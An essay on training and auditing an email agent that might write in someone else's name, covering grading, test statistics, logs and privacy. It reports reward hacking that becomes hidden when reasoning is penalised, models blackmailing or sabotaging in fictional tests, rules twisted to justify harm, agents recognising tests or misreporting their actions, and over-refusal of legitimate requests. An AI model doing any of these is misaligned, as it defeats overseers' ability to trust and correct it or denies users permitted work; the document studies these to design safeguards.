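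The mix of training requests can also make an agent too suspicious. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, which is a sensible way to give a model enough practice with both, but real requests aren't split evenly. Suppose "this is urgent" appears 50 times as often in illegitimate requests as in legitimate ones. In an even mix, an urgent request is illegitimate 98% of the time. If only one real request in a thousand is illegitimate, an urgent one is illegitimate about 5% of the time, so the agent should ask a question instead of assuming the request is illegitimate.

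### Why the grader shouldn't penalise the reasoning

Before it acts, an agent may write down its reasoning, such as "Tom replies faster to David, so I'll write as David". Having the grader penalise sentences like this is risky, as a training run at Google showed.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task, also covered the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions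 of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

If those features fairly measure actual shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. The fall in mentions was therefore not evidence of better behaviour.

The grader should penalise the email agent for sending the message as David, but it should not score the sentence about Tom's reply times, because an investigator may need that sentence later.

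### Teaching the reasons

A developer can also train a model on written principles and the reasons for them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that this can change what a model learns from identical examples. They trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and another on documents that explained it by their American origin. They then trained both copies on the same examples of cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer affordable things in other areas, such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

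In David's case, the documents could explain that Tom relies on David's name to know who is responsible for the message, that only David can authorize its use, and that both points hold however the message reaches Tom. A model that had learned this might apply it to a text message or a calendar invitation that no example covered.

Explaining a rule also seems to make models less likely to twist it. In the same research, models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. One model did this 20% of the time, but more detailed rules reduced the figure to 12%, and explanations reduced it to 2%. An agent with a bare rule against writing as David without permission could similarly decide that he had "obviously" given it. Learning the principles first may help less as examples accumulate, since Li and colleagues found that one model did about as well without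 the documents once it had enough examples with written reasoning.

Anthropic had similar results with Claude Sonnet 4. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed the model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well reduced this rate to 15%, while examples that also included the assistant's ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of direct examples. A developer could try the same with conversations about whether to sign a colleague's name, though a method that reduces blackmail may work less well when the request seems like a harmless favour.

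Different employers may want different rules. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training request with a randomly chosen set of principles, so that the model learns to reason from whatever principles it receives. One company could then require a label on every email, while another required only the named person's permission. The developer would have to prevent Maria from adding a principle that let her write as anyone.

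### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose testers send a trained agent 300 illegitimate impersonation requests and it complies with none. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). The result therefore rules out only rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

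Suppose that people ask the agent to write in someone's name a million times a day, that one request in a thousand is illegitimate, and that the agent wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests.

| Requests | Number a day | Error rate | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate | 1,000 | Up to 1% | Up to 10 wrongful sends |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 2% | 19,980 false refusals |

With ten wrongful sends, the agent refuses 20,970 requests, of which 990 (4.7%) are illegitimate and the other 19,980 are legitimate.

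The estimate of ten could be too low. It assumes that real requests resemble the tests, but a dishonest user can keep rewording a request until it works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of ten attempts will work. Users may also share a wording that works, and the failure rate for that wording could be close to 100%.

### The errors each view would accept

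Suppose agents receive 1,000 wrongful requests and 999,000 legitimate ones each day, and a stricter setting cuts the rate of wrongful compliance from 2% to 1% but raises false refusals from 1% to 2%. Each day, the stricter setting prevents ten wrongful sends and blocks another 9,990 legitimate requests. It is worth using only if a wrongful send is at least 999 times as bad as a false refusal. That is easily true of an email that diverts a large payment, but probably not of one that moves a meeting.

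People who think the agent should always write as itself would reject the figure of one illegitimate request in a thousand, because they consider every request for an unlabelled message illegitimate. They can accept a refusal rate of nearly 100% for such requests because the agent can still send a labelled version. They should worry about false refusals in which the agent won't send a labelled email either.

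If a person must send every message, an agent that wrongly refuses to send one does little harm, because it can still leave a draft. The main drawback of this rule is the time people spend reading drafts. At thirty seconds each, a million drafts a day would take more than 8,300 hours to read. The agent or the mail system would also have to catch a draft signed "David" before Maria sends it herself.

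Supporters of the permission view have reason to care about both errors, because a wrongful send ignores David's refusal and a false refusal ignores his consent. They should prefer that the agent ask the named person instead of refusing. If it asked in all 19,980 cases and each answer took a minute, people would spend a total of 333 hours a day answering, but only a minute each.

Supporters of the harm view would set different limits for different messages. They might tolerate ten unauthorised meeting emails a day to avoid thousands of refusals, but not ten unauthorised requests for money. This is the most efficient of the four approaches if the agent can judge what is at stake. If it can't, it will start to make errors about payments as often as it does about meetings.

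### Test mailboxes and logs

An audit would check whether the deployed agent behaves as the developer intended. The scheme proposed here combines several existing methods.

Auditors would start by setting up a company directory and test mailboxes with years of plausible mail for an invented Maria, David and Tom. They would then run the paired cases and check what arrives in Tom's inbox instead of relying on the agent's report. Some cases should put David's "no" in an old thread. In others, it should arrive while the agent is working, because an agent that checks only at the beginning would miss it.

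For real mail, the company would keep a log that links each message to an instruction and an approval.

| What the log records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Maria's instruction and its time | Whether anybody asked for the message |
| The account, display name, signature and recipients | Whose name Tom saw |
| Who approved the message, from which login, and within what limits | Whether the approval came from David or only from Maria |
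| Fingerprints of the approved text and the sent text | Whether the agent changed anything after approval |
| Refusals and questions, with the agent's reasons | Whether it turned away legitimate requests |
| The model version and settings | Whether failures began with an update |

The mail system should write the log, since an agent that gives Maria a false account of its actions might also give one to an auditor. Even a complete log can contain a false approval, such as one that Maria sent from David's mailbox.

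### Asking the people whose names appear

Auditors can find some false approvals by showing David a message that went out in his name and asking whether he had agreed to it. The air quality district heard from only five of 172 people, so auditors should follow up by telephone until most of the people they ask have answered. If the message was an invitation to Tom's surprise party, they should wait until after the party to ask.

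Purely random checks would find very few wrongful messages. In the example above, the agent sends about 979,000 messages a day, ten of them wrongfully, so auditors would have to check nearly 98,000 to expect to find one. They should concentrate on messages in which the name at the bottom isn't the account holder's. If there are 10,000 of these a day and all ten wrongful ones are among them, 1,000 checks will find one on average. For the same reason, auditors should do extra checks on messages about money or to new recipients. To estimate the overall failure rate, they then have to correct for having checked some kinds of message more than others.

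False refusals are much easier to find. In a random sample of 200 refused requests, about 190 would be legitimate, and a company that reviewed them would know within a day that its agent was too strict.

### The privacy cost

Auditors who read mail to protect David also intrude on other people's privacy. Tom's replies may mention his health or his firm's finances, and he never agreed to let an auditor read them. A log of every instruction would also give Maria's employer a detailed record of her working day.

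Fingerprints reduce how much an auditor has to read. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. If the codes for the approved and sent versions of a message match, the auditor knows that the agent changed nothing, without seeing either version. The company should compute the codes with a secret key. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message like "Monday at ten is fine", compute its code and look for a match. Somebody still has to read a sample of the messages, because a fingerprint can't show whether the agent made something up, such as an illness.

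The company could limit that reading to messages in the sample or under complaint, hide passages unrelated to the question, and delete the copies after a fixed period. The most intrusive tests could use volunteers' mailboxes, though their correspondents would still need protection. Audits would require the least reading under the rule that an agent always writes as itself, and the most under the harm view, because an auditor can't tell whether a message hurt anybody without knowing what it said.

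### Outside testers and agents that recognise a test

A company that audits its own agent has an interest in a good result. AI companies already let outsiders test some risks. Google's Gemini 4 report has sections on independent external testing, including for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and such testing could also cover impersonation. Outside comparisons also show differences between companies. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Impersonation would need its own comparison, because cheating on a task is different from writing in a real person's name.

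Outside testers should keep their test cases secret from the developer. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations similar to a test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on other measures, which made the remaining problems harder to detect. Testers could replace leaked cases using Liu and colleagues' method, which can generate new pairs automatically.

Secret cases don't help if the agent can tell that Maria isn't real. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. Testers can make the mailboxes more realistic and compare runs where the agent mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. Neither method is conclusive, because an agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

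Auditors can compare the test results with the checks with named people, which cover messages the agent sent to real recipients. If 1,000 checks on messages in other people's names found 30 that nobody had authorised, instead of the expected one, the agent would be sending about 300 unauthorised messages a day. That could mean that the agent had recognised the tests, that the test requests were too easy, or that far more than one user in a thousand was asking it to impersonate someone. The log of instructions would help the auditors work out which.
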